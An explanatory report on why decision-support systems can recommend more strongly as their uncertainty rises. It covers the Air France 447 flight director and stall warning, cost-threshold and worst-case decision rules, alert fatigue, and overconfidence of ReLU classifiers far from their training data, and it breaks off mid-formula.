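# Decision-support systems that recommend more strongly as their uncertainty rises: failure modes and design remedies

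## What does it mean for advice to grow stronger as confidence falls?

A decision-support system is software that advises a person who keeps the authority to decide. Examples include a hospital program that warns a doctor of a possible infection and a cockpit display that shows a pilot where to point the nose. An autopilot is not a decision-support system, because it moves the controls itself.

Some decision-support systems give stronger advice when they have less evidence for it, although one would expect the advice to weaken. A program may have learned from ten thousand cases like the one at hand or from none, and its sensors may agree or contradict each other. In the cases where these systems have the least evidence, they give advice more often, in firmer words or with more drastic consequences, and users often follow it. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with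 machines), statistics, medicine, military studies and machine learning have each encountered parts of this problem, mostly without a common name for it.

### Uncertainty, confidence and calibration

Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the case itself and would remain even with more training data. Someone who has watched a million throws of a fair die predicts the next one no better than someone who has watched a thousand. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's own lack of knowledge. A program that learned to spot skin cancer almost entirely from photographs of pale skin has high epistemic uncertainty about a photograph of dark skin, and training it on more photographs of dark skin would reduce that uncertainty.

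A single probability may not show which of the two kinds of uncertainty it reflects. A 50% chance of rain may be based on hundreds of similar days, half of them wet, or on no comparable days. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the statistical tradition long treated uncertainty as nearly the same as probability, and that practical applications and safety requirements have made the distinction between the two kinds more important.

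The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing how physicists and machine-learning researchers use the terms, ties epistemic uncertainty to the trained model's parameters and says a larger training set would reduce it. But "more data" can mean more cases or more facts about each case. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model that classifies cases by one measurement. The classes overlap, so aleatoric uncertainty is high. Adding a second measurement separates the classes, but it also scatters the cases over a larger space with more empty regions, so epistemic uncertainty rises. On a hospital ward, the first measurement might be temperature and the second a blood marker. The marker distinguishes patients whom temperature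 alone could not, but it also produces combinations of the two measurements that no earlier patient had.

So one program may be uncertain about a patient when another is not. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. The two labels are still useful if we remember that they describe a particular system with particular inputs.

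Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer being correct, expressed as a number or in words like "probably". For example, a program might call a mole harmless with 90% confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

Calibration is a property of a whole group of answers, so it can hide overconfidence on some of them. Suppose a program gives a thousand answers at 80% confidence. It is right on 84% of 900 familiar cases and 44% of 100 unusual ones, which makes 756 plus 44, or 800, correct answers. The program is perfectly calibrated overall, but if there are two possible answers, a doctor with an unusual patient would be right more often by tossing a coin.

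Stated confidence is an output and can be wrong like any other, so "the system's uncertainty" has to mean how little evidence the system has in a given case, whether or not its stated confidence reflects this. An outsider can estimate this uncertainty from, for example, the error rate on similar cases or disagreement among sensors. A program that displays 95% confidence for a kind of patient it has no data on is very uncertain in this sense.

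### How hard a system pushes

Recommendation strength is how hard a system pushes its user towards an action. It has four dimensions, and the infection program can illustrate them all:

- **How often it advises.** The program can raise an alert for ten patients in a hundred or for forty.
- **How firmly it words the advice.** "Antibiotics may help" is weaker than "start antibiotics now".
- **How drastic the advised action is.** A blood test commits the doctor to less than a transfer to intensive care.
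- **How prominently it shows the advice.** A grey line in the patient's record is easy to pass over, while a window that blocks the screen until the doctor answers is not.

These dimensions do not add up to a single score, and they can move in different directions. A hospital may soften an alert's wording but leave the blocking window in place. Anyone who says that a system recommends too strongly should therefore say on which dimension.

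Let *u(x)* be the system's uncertainty about case *x*, and *s(x)* the strength of its recommendation on one of the four dimensions. This report uses the term "inversion" for a range of cases over which *s* rises as *u* rises, since the pattern has no settled name. The cases compared should have about as much at stake, because very sick patients may be both harder to assess and more in need of drastic treatment. Not every inversion is a mistake. If doing too little would be far worse than doing too much, uncertainty can be a good reason to recommend the stronger action.

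People easily confuse an inversion with plain overconfidence. Suppose two programs are each right on 85% of familiar cases and 55% of unusual ones. The first states 95% confidence on familiar cases and 65% on unusual ones. Its confidence is ten points too high on both but still falls where it should, so subtracting ten points corrects it, and a user can at least learn to discount it. The second states 80% on familiar cases and 95% on unusual ones. Subtracting ten points would still leave its confidence highest where it is most often wrong, so a user who gives more weight to its confident answers makes things worse.

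Referral means handing a case to a person for decision. A system that refers more cases as it becomes less sure is doing roughly what it should, but this can also look like an inversion because the doctor gets more messages when the system is in doubt. The word "escalation" adds to the confusion because it covers both referrals and stronger recommendations. The difference is whether the message favours one of the options the person has to choose between. "The program cannot read this scan, please look at it yourself" favours none of them, but "Admit for observation" favours one, even if the only reason for it was that the program could not read the scan. Some messages fall in between, such as a red "urgent review" banner, which names no treatment but which a tired doctor could well mistake for a diagnosis.

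### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French civil aviation accident investigator, reconstructs much of what the cockpit instruments showed, almost second by second. BEA does not assign blame, which is still before the courts. A Paris appeals court reversed a lower court and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported.

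Two advisory systems matter here. The flight director draws crossbars on each pilot's main display, and the horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose. The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound, goes off when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeds a threshold. Beyond a certain angle a wing loses lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose.

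#### The loss of airspeed

The aeroplane measured its airspeed through three separate channels, each fed by a Pitot probe, a tube that takes in air from ahead. Shortly after 2:10 in the morning, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, leaving two copilots to fly manually while the captain rested.

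The automation in effect referred the flying to the pilots when the computers could no longer reconcile their speed readings. BEA found that several computers had identified the problem, but the cockpit's message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and not the cause. The screen also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

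The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply and the aeroplane began to climb. BEA attributes the first pull largely to surprise and is less certain why he kept pulling. According to its simulation, altitude would have changed little if he had made no inputs.

#### The bars that came back

The flight director needs at least two of the three air-data sources to be valid, and a source counts as invalid when it differs too much from the other two. When two sources are invalid, the flight director's bars disappear, but it stays switched on. The bars return automatically once two sources have been valid again for about one second, whereas a pilot has to press a button to restore the autopilot and the automatic thrust.

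On this flight the bars vanished at 2:10:08. Over the next forty seconds they returned and vanished three times, and at 2:10:47 they came back and stayed for almost a minute.

The second return, at 2:10:26, brought a new target of a 6,000-feet-per-minute climb, about the rate at which the aeroplane was already climbing. The left-hand airspeed was still wrong, and so was the speed on the standby instrument, which shares its probe with the third channel. At least one of the two sources that the computers had accepted must therefore have been wrong. The computers tested whether the sources agreed, but iced probes can agree on a false speed. BEA examined thirteen other cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s, and in two of them an autopilot went back on while two speeds matched but were both false. Agreement between sensors is a reasonable stand-in for confidence as long as the sensors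 fail one at a time, but ice can make them all fail together.

As it happened, the bars called for nose-down at first during that spell, which was the right direction.

The nose-up guidance that mattered most began when the bars returned at 2:10:47. It was probably based on valid speeds, since the left-hand channel had been valid again since about 2:10:36 and the second channel since 2:10:46 at the latest. But the bars now held a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute, which was wrong for an aeroplane that was already above 37,000 feet and had lost some fifty knots. The stall warning sounded four seconds after the bars returned and lasted 54 seconds. For about 49 of those seconds, the bars were on the display with the same target, which contradicted what a pilot should do in a stall.

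BEA considers it likely that he tried to follow the bars, but says elsewhere in the same report that this is not certain. The bars cannot have started the climb, which began before any of them pointed upwards, but BEA gives plausible reasons for thinking that they influenced him later. They are green and sit in the middle of the display, while a change in their target shows up only in a small status line that a busy pilot may not read. And because the bars disappear when their data fail, a pilot may take their return as a sign that they can be trusted. If he did follow the bars, he made what human-factors researchers call a commission error, which means acting on wrong machine advice. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking the available evidence.

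The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires the crew to switch off the flight directors because their cues may be irrelevant. Neither copilot called for the procedure, and BEA found no sign that any crew in the thirteen other cases had applied it, so it is hard to blame the omission on two individuals. A safeguard seems weak if it depends on startled people remembering to turn off the advice.

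#### The warning that stopped

The stall warning had a threshold that depended on Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) and a validity rule that depended on airspeed, and both went wrong.

The first fault came within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, when the stall warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second. According to the BEA's reconstruction, it should have lasted until about 2:10:15 and then sounded again. The warning's threshold is higher at low Mach numbers. With all three probes iced, the measured Mach numbers were far too low, so the threshold probably jumped to around 10 degrees and silenced the warning. Hearing only two fragments may have made the crew doubt the warning when it later sounded for longer.

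The second fault is better known. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stops. This rule is sensible because the sensors need proper airflow to read accurately, and false alarms lead pilots to ignore the warning. But it also silences the warning when an aeroplane is so deeply stalled that its measured speeds drop below 60 knots. The warning stopped this way around 2:11:45, just after the captain returned to the cockpit, while the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aeroplane was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

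Half a minute later the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The angle of attack came down, the speeds became valid, and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he appears to have responded by raising the nose, which was the wrong thing to do but lowered the measured speed and stopped the warning. The warning continued to work this way for the rest of the descent and came on ten more times.

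We cannot say that this silence caused the crash, because BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover when the captain returned, and the copilots had not reacted properly to 54 seconds of continuous warning. But it is a very clear example of a setting for an omission error, which is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. The silence when the readings did not qualify was indistinguishable from the silence when there was no stall. People also misread this kind of silence in less extreme settings.

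#### Why it is not a pure inversion

On the four dimensions, neither system gave stronger advice as its data got worse. The bars had one colour, one size and one position, and they disappeared when the computers detected that two sources had failed. The stall warning also stopped when its readings no longer qualified. Both systems were abstaining, or withholding advice on a given case. Abstention was the stall warning's failure, even though it is the first remedy most people would propose for an inversion.

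The closest thing to an inversion was in how the pilot perceived the bars. Because they vanished and returned, they may have gained credibility during the minute in which they least deserved it. The display also presented their guidance the same way after two hours of steady readings as it did after half a minute of nonsense and one second of agreement. By comparison, in December 2010 the European aviation regulator, EASA, told crews in this situation to leave the autopilot off until the airspeeds had been consistent with flight for thirty seconds.

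The BEA asked EASA to have both designs reviewed, seeking less advice from the flight director and possibly more from the stall warning. It suggested that the flight director's bars should perhaps return only when a pilot re-engages them, and it wanted them to disappear or show the correct order during a stall warning. It also asked for a review of how the stall warning operates at very low measured speeds, since it might be better for the warning never to switch off.

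## When does uncertainty justify a stronger recommendation?

After the loss of flight 447, the BEA wanted less advice from the flight director and possibly more from the stall warning, although false airspeed readings had disrupted both. Both requests could be right, partly because the two systems' errors have different consequences. A false stall warning usually does far less harm than a missed stall, so a doubtful warning may still be worth giving. The flight director's bar points to one exact pitch, which can be harmful if it is too high or too low, and bad data give no reason to prefer one error to the other.

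### The cost threshold

Suppose the hospital's infection program can either recommend antibiotics or stay silent, and the doctor always goes along with it. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the infection. Let C_FP be the harm from a false positive, meaning antibiotics for a patient who did not need them, and C_FN the harm from a false negative, meaning an untreated infection. Correct choices count as zero harm.

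Advice to treat is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected loss of silence is *p* × C_FN. Treatment is the better advice when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN, or equivalently *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.10. The program should therefore advise antibiotics for a patient with a 12% chance of infection, even though that patient is 88% likely to be free of it. Banks do much the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also shows that with two possible states and two possible actions, the consequences affect the decision only through this one threshold. A hospital therefore has to decide how many needless courses of antibiotics it would accept to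 avoid one missed infection, but it doesn't have to put a price on a death.

For car collision alarms, *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests that a miss might be ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11. Other authors use a slightly different set-up, in which protection costs *C* whether or not the danger arrives, and an unprotected user loses *L* if it does. The threshold is then *C*/*L*. If protection costs as much as the loss, the threshold is 1 and no alarm is worthwhile. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018) likewise found, in records of administrative processes including the handling of traffic fines, that never raising an alarm was cheapest when the bad outcome cost no more than the intervention.

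For given costs, the rule depends only on *p*. Two patients with *p* = 0.06 get the same advice, even if one estimate is based on thousands of similar patients and the other on very few. Uncertainty can therefore change the advice only by changing *p*.

### Noise can raise or lower the alarm rate

Suppose the costs are still 1 and 9 and that 40 in 1,000 patients have the infection, a base rate of 4%. A perfect sensor raises an alarm for only those 40.

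A worse sensor might have 90% sensitivity (it detects 90% of infections) and 85% specificity (it correctly clears 85% of uninfected patients). It would come up positive for 36 of the 40 infected patients and 144 of the 960 others, so one in five of its 180 positives would be correct. Since 0.20 is above the threshold of 0.10, the program should raise an alarm on every positive. The program is working correctly, but its alarm rate has risen from 4% to 18% because its sensor is worse.

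If the specificity keeps falling, the alarm rate climbs further and then drops to zero:

| Sensor | Best alarm rate | *p* after a positive | Loss per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 18% | 0.20 | 180 |
| 90% sensitivity, 67% specificity | 35% | 0.102 | 353 |
| 90% sensitivity, 66% specificity | 0% | 0.099 | 360 |
| Useless | 0% | 0.04 | 360 |

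At 66% specificity, a positive reading no longer raises *p* above 0.10, so the program does best to ignore the sensor. With a useless sensor, every patient stays at the base rate of 4%, so the program should never raise an alarm.

The result for the useless sensor depends on the base rate. On a ward where 15% of patients have the infection, a negative result from the 90%/85% sensor lowers *p* to about 2%, and the program should make no recommendation. If the laboratory loses the sample, *p* stays at 15% and the program should recommend treatment. This inversion, in which the program recommends more strongly because it has less information, is correct given the harms assumed here for unnecessary and missed treatment. On the 4% ward, the program should make no recommendation if the sample is lost.

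Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, put students in almost exactly this position. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Some students knew only that the loss would occur in about half the rounds. Their best policy was to buy protection every time when it cost 25 tokens and never when it cost 75. They chose the better action in roughly 70% to 77% of the cases that Bolton and Katok measured.

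Noise in shaking forecasts can justify a much lower alert threshold for earthquake warnings. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated an ideal system that is given an earthquake's size and position the moment it begins. It still cannot predict the shaking at a given address well, because actual shaking typically varies by a factor of two around the forecast. Small earthquakes are also so much more common than large ones that most damaging shaking comes from earthquakes that would not normally cause damage.

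In their simulation for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration reaches 20% of gravity, alerting at *p* ≥ 0.5 caught only 28% of the damaging earthquakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised this to 73%, but 70% of the alerts were then false. For users whose damage would cost 100 times as much as the protective action, a threshold of 0.05 cut losses by 80%, compared with 28% at 0.5, even though 79% of the alerts were false. Someone who counted only false alerts would probably think the system with the lower threshold was faulty. The formula would set the threshold even lower for these users, at 0.01.

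### Acting on the worst case

The expected-loss rule needs a single value of *p*, and sometimes there is no obvious one to use. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart disease risk. The answers ranged from 25% to 53%. Economists call this kind of doubt about the probability itself "ambiguity", which is close to what machine-learning researchers mean by epistemic uncertainty.

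One response to uncertainty is the worst-case rule, which uses the upper end of the plausible range instead of the best estimate. Suppose the infection program estimates *p* at 0.06 for two patients. The first resembles many earlier patients, so the plausible range is 0.05 to 0.07. The second resembles almost none, so the range is 0.01 to 0.20. Under the expected-loss rule, the program recommends treating neither patient, because 0.06 is below the treatment threshold of 0.10. Under the worst-case rule, it recommends treating only the second, because 0.20 is above the threshold and 0.07 is below it. The best estimate and the costs are the same for both patients, so the recommendations differ only because the second estimate is more uncertain.

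The best-known formal version is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler set out in *Maxmin expected utility* in 1989. The decision-maker works out the expected result of each option under every probability in the range, then picks the option whose worst expected result is best. For the second patient, the worst expected loss is 0.99 for treatment, at *p* = 0.01, and 1.80 for silence, at *p* = 0.20, so the decision-maker chooses treatment. For the first patient, the worst expected losses are 0.95 for treatment and 0.63 for silence, so the decision-maker chooses silence.

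Maxmin and the simpler upper-end rule can give different answers near the threshold. With a probability range of 0.01 to 0.105, the upper-end rule favors treatment, but maxmin narrowly favors silence, because the worst-case expected loss is 0.945 for silence and 0.99 for treatment. The two rules always agree if the loss from treating is the same for sick and healthy patients.

#### The case for caution

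Gilboa and Marinacci argue mainly that a single probability cannot express ignorance. Someone with no basis for choosing between 25% and 53% can still pick a number, but Gilboa and Marinacci doubt that it is rational to base important decisions on an arbitrary number.

Many people's choices also fit the worst-case rule better than any single probability. The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. In one later version, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. People often prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, which suggests that they think black is more likely. But they also often prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow", which suggests the opposite. The preferred bet in each pair is the one with known odds. *Ambiguity preferences for health* (Attema, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2018) reports experiments on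 health choices in which unknown odds made people more pessimistic about losses, though not about gains. So a patient might well want a doctor to lean towards the worst case.

Another argument is precaution, which is strongest when a miss would be irreversible. For 1,000 patients like the second one, if the estimate of 0.06 is right, treating nobody leads to a total loss of 540 and treating everybody leads to a loss of 940. If the true figure is 0.20, the losses are 1,800 and 800. The worst-case rule, which treats everybody, therefore adds 400 to the loss if the estimate is right and prevents a loss of 1,000 if the upper end is. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it should know how large the added loss could be.

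#### The case against it

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that the choices in Ellsberg's example are mistakes. People who make them consistently will in some situations let money they have already spent sway a decision, or turn down free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the choices come from a habit that works well elsewhere. Assuming the worst makes sense when an opponent can rig the odds, as a swindler can with an urn, but no opponent sets the frequency of a disease. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the apparently absurd consequences are trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. The dispute is unresolved, but a worst-case rule seems easier to defend in fraud detection or air defence, where there is an opponent, than on a hospital ward.

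A more practical problem is that whoever chooses how to calculate the range also decides much of the advice, perhaps without noticing. The wider the range, the more often its upper end crosses the threshold. A program with no information would have a range from 0 to 1 and would advise treatment for everyone.

Planning for the worst case can also favour doing less. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, show that aversion to ambiguity makes treatment more attractive when the diagnosis is uncertain and less attractive when the treatment's effects are uncertain. There is some weak evidence of the second tendency among neurologists who treat multiple sclerosis. In *Decision-making in Multiple Sclerosis*, 86.4% of those who strongly disliked ambiguous bets about money failed to step up treatment when they should have, compared with 63.5% of the others,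 but the link was not clear when the bets concerned health. The theoretical result still matters for design, because a program that uses the worst case for the infection but only the average for the drug will recommend the drug whenever information is scarce. Calling this "caution" is misleading, because the program leaves out the uncertainty about the drug's effects.

Whom the adviser serves may also matter. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) discusses the view that a doctor may defer to one patient's dislike of ambiguity, but that a regulator writing guidelines for everyone should not. A decision-support system used in a thousand hospitals seems closer to the regulator than to the doctor.

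### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The calculations so far assume that the doctor acts on every alert. Designers of safety systems often set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false. After many false alarms, users become less likely to comply with new ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Alert fatigue is a broader term, mostly from medicine, for declining attention to alerts that are too numerous or too rarely useful.

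Bolton and Katok measured the cry-wolf effect in their token game, which gave some students only a recommendation and others only the probability of a loss. The more false alarms students had seen, the less often they followed advice to depart from their usual choice, and the effect was larger for those given only a recommendation. When protection was expensive but the forecast made it worthwhile, students given the recommendation followed it in 62% of their choices, while those shown the probability chose correctly in 88%. False alarms did not reduce compliance with advice to do the usual thing, but warnings are useful mainly when they change what someone would have done.

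Reducing false alarms does not always improve decisions. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants used a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. A designer who removes a few false alarms to win back trust may therefore gain little.

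Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined more than a million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also lower where a larger share of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the separate alerts about drug interactions and allergies. But the researchers compared clinicians rather than changing the number of alerts, so other differences between practices may explain part of the pattern. They also found no sign that clinicians responded less to newly introduced reminders over time, and an earlier review they cite found no relation between alert volume and override rates across studies.

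Evidence from driving is mixed as well. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they did not. The cry-wolf effect is real in some settings, but its size cannot be assumed.

When doctors follow a smaller share of alerts as the number of alerts rises, the threshold for a single alert is too low for a whole system. Suppose that in one week the infection program can send alerts for 20 patients with *p* = 0.50 and 100 patients with *p* = 0.12. If treating an uninfected patient carries a loss of 1 and failing to treat an infected one carries a loss of 9, treatment reduces the expected loss by 10*p* − 1, which is 4 for each patient in the first group and 0.2 for each in the second. Both groups pass the threshold. Suppose also that doctors follow 90% of the alerts if the program sends only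 the first 20, but 60% if it sends all 120. Sending 20 alerts reduces the expected loss by 20 × 4 × 0.9 = 72, while sending all 120 reduces it by only (80 + 20) × 0.6 = 60. Each extra alert was worth sending by itself, but together they made the result worse because doctors followed fewer of the alerts for the patients who most needed treatment.

### Advising a test or a reversible step

A program that can only recommend treatment or stay silent must do one or the other even when uncertainty is high. If it can also recommend gathering more information, through a blood test for example, uncertainty can be a good reason to recommend that more strongly.

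Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, divide the probability scale in three. Below a "testing threshold" the doctor should neither test nor treat, above a "test-treatment threshold" the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the doctor should test and let the result decide. For a test that does no harm itself, Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* gives a formula for the lower one:

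(1 − specificity) × risk / [(1 − specificity) × risk + sensitivity × benefit].

Here "risk" is the harm from treatment and "benefit" is what treatment gains for a sick patient. If the risk is 1, the benefit is 9 and the test has the 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity used above, the lower threshold is about 0.02 and the upper threshold is about 0.49. A positive result at the lower threshold, or a negative result at the upper one, would bring *p* to 0.10, the treatment threshold. Outside this range, the result could not change whether the doctor treats the patient.

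Both patients with *p* = 0.06 fall in the middle zone. Silence has an expected loss of 0.54 for each of them, and testing first reduces it to about 0.20. The difference, 0.34, is the value of information, and the test is worth doing if its burden in money, time and discomfort is no greater than that. The expected-loss rule and the worst-case rule disagreed about treating the second patient, but with this test available, testing first has a lower expected loss than either treatment or silence.

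A wider range can also make information much more valuable, even though it did not affect whether to treat. Suppose the second patient's range of 0.01 to 0.20 reflects doubt about which of two groups the patient belongs to, and an old medical record would settle it. For the average to be 0.06, the chance of belonging to the high-risk group must be about 26%. If the record shows that the patient is in that group, the doctor will treat, which reduces the expected loss by 1, from 1.80 to 0.80. Looking up the record is therefore worth 26% of 1, or 0.26. For the first patient, a record would put the risk between 0.05 and 0.07, which would not change the decision, so looking it up is worth nothing.

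Doctors' usual thresholds may allow too little testing. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that the standard calculation undervalues tests because it treats each result as yes or no, when many tests give a graded reading. In Sevim and Felder's model, doctors who dislike ambiguity about the diagnosis start testing at a lower probability of disease, but they also start treating without a test at a lower probability. A program designed to treat ambiguity the same way could skip the test in some of the cases where it is most useful.

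If no test is available, a step the doctor can reverse may serve instead. Suppose a night of observation adds 0.1 to an uninfected patient's loss and reduces an infected patient's loss by 2. By the cost rule, observation is better than silence once *p* exceeds 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, so it suits a patient at 0.06, whose risk is too low to justify antibiotics. Observation may also give the doctor time to learn more. Minson and colleagues draw a similar contrast for earthquakes. Taking cover under a desk takes a few seconds, so people can do it at the slightest warning, while an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million and may not be worth triggering on such uncertain alerts.

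But tests and observation take up beds and clinicians' attention, and a program that recommends a blood test whenever its uncertainty is high will also cause alert fatigue. The same comparison determines when the program should abstain. It should pass the case to a person when the expected loss from making a recommendation is greater than the expected loss from handing the case over.

### Telling a justified rise from a defect

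These arguments suggest that strengthening a recommendation as uncertainty rises is justified if the stronger recommendation has the lowest expected loss of all the available options, including silence, a test and a reversible step. Otherwise, the increase is a defect. The calculation should use the best available estimate of *p* and losses that the people responsible have stated, including harm from the action itself and any reduced attention to other alerts.

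When a blood sample is lost, the program's advice to give antibiotics is justified on the 15% ward if nobody can repeat the test in time. It is not justified on the 4% ward, or on either ward if a new sample would take ten minutes and waiting would do no harm.

An outsider can check part of this by changing how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm is now nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.90, and the program should stop recommending action in nearly all its doubtful cases. If it still recommends action just as strongly, the relative harm of the two errors was never the reason for its strong recommendations. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies a similar standard to the decision whether a system should act or pass a task on, and considers a system badly built if its threshold cannot change with the stakes. A program can pass this check and still estimate *p*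 poorly.

The consequences of errors can justify more frequent alerts, a more drastic action, a more prominent display or firmer wording about what to do, but not a claim of greater certainty about the diagnosis. At *p* = 0.12, the program may be right to advise antibiotics, but "infection likely" would be false, and a doctor who believed it might stop looking for the real cause of the fever.

A hospital that prefers the worst-case rule can still defend it as a deliberate exception to the criterion. It would have to state how it calculates the range and how many extra false alarms it accepts, and consider the worst case for the treatment as well as the disease. A program that does the same thing by accident, because its designers never considered what it would do with a patient unlike any in its data, is much harder to defend.

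The criterion requires a decent estimate of *p* for the cases the system has the least information on. The system's own estimate may be badly wrong in those cases, so anyone applying the criterion has to rely on outside evidence, such as the base rate or the outcomes of similar patients. For a truly new kind of case, neither may exist, and then little supports a strong recommendation to treat except someone's explicit choice to be cautious.

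## How can a statistical model recommend most strongly where it knows least?

The calculations so far treated the probability *p*, or a range for it, as given. A real program has to estimate *p*, and its estimate can be most extreme for the patients with the least data. A model may extrapolate beyond its training data, or a program may pick the highest of several noisy estimates. Designers sometimes add a bonus for uncertainty on purpose. Software that finds gaps in a patient's record often fills them in and answers as usual. These problems need different corrections, and the evidence that they occur in systems in use also differs.

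### Extrapolation far from the training data

Many modern classifiers (programs that sort cases into classes, such as infected and uninfected) are neural networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a classifier becomes almost fully confident about cases far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

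The proof relies on each unit in the network being either on or off. While no unit switches, the network reduces to one weighted sum per class, so each class's score changes at a constant rate as the inputs change. Each on/off pattern covers a convex region of possible inputs, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot return to it. Multiplying a patient's measurements by larger and larger factors moves the inputs along a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, this line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, one class's score rises steadily relative to the others.

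The network converts scores into probabilities with a formula that depends only on the gaps between the scores. With two classes and a gap of *g*, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*)). If the gap grows in proportion to distance, a gap of 2 becomes 4 and then 8 as the distance doubles twice. Confidence then rises from 88% to 98% to 99.97%, although the network had no training data at any of these distances. The only exception is when the scores of different classes change at exactly the same rate, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network.

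Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. It doesn't work here because the gap between scores still grows without limit after the division. Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't work either, because confidence is high in these cases.

The problem extends beyond neural networks to logistic regression, the kind of formula behind many clinical risk scores. Logistic regression uses a single weighted sum for all inputs, so it extrapolates in the same way. Some classifiers avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks, which score a case by its closeness to stored examples, give every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

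#### How far is far?

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. A laboratory value or a date can go far beyond the training data, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks on images as well. One network, trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-10 photo collection, had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of the same kinds, 80% on pictures of house numbers and about 83% on smoothed random noise. The network was seriously overconfident on the unfamiliar images, but it was still less confident than on the familiar ones, so this was not an inversion.

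The researchers deliberately searched for the inversion. They multiplied the pixel values of each noise image until the network was 99.9% confident, then cut the values back to the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident on nearly all of these images. An ordinary hospital scan is unlikely to resemble an image constructed this way, so the result shows that the inversion can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

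The proposed fix adds noise images to the training data and penalises the network for any confidence on them, including on the nearby variant of each image that it is most confident about. Average confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not suffer. Confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but it stayed at 76% on photographs of other kinds of objects, which are closer to what a deployed system would meet. The theorem also still holds after this training. The typical noise image still reached 99.9% confidence, but at 45 times its original values instead of 8.

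#### Averaging over plausible models

Ordinary training ends with a single set of weights. A Bayesian network instead keeps a distribution over plausible weights and averages their predictions. Small disagreements about the weights become large disagreements about the score far from the data, which should lower confidence there. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes it is enough to do this in the network's last layer. Their approximation replaces the gap *g* by

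*g* / √(1 + (π/8) × *v*),

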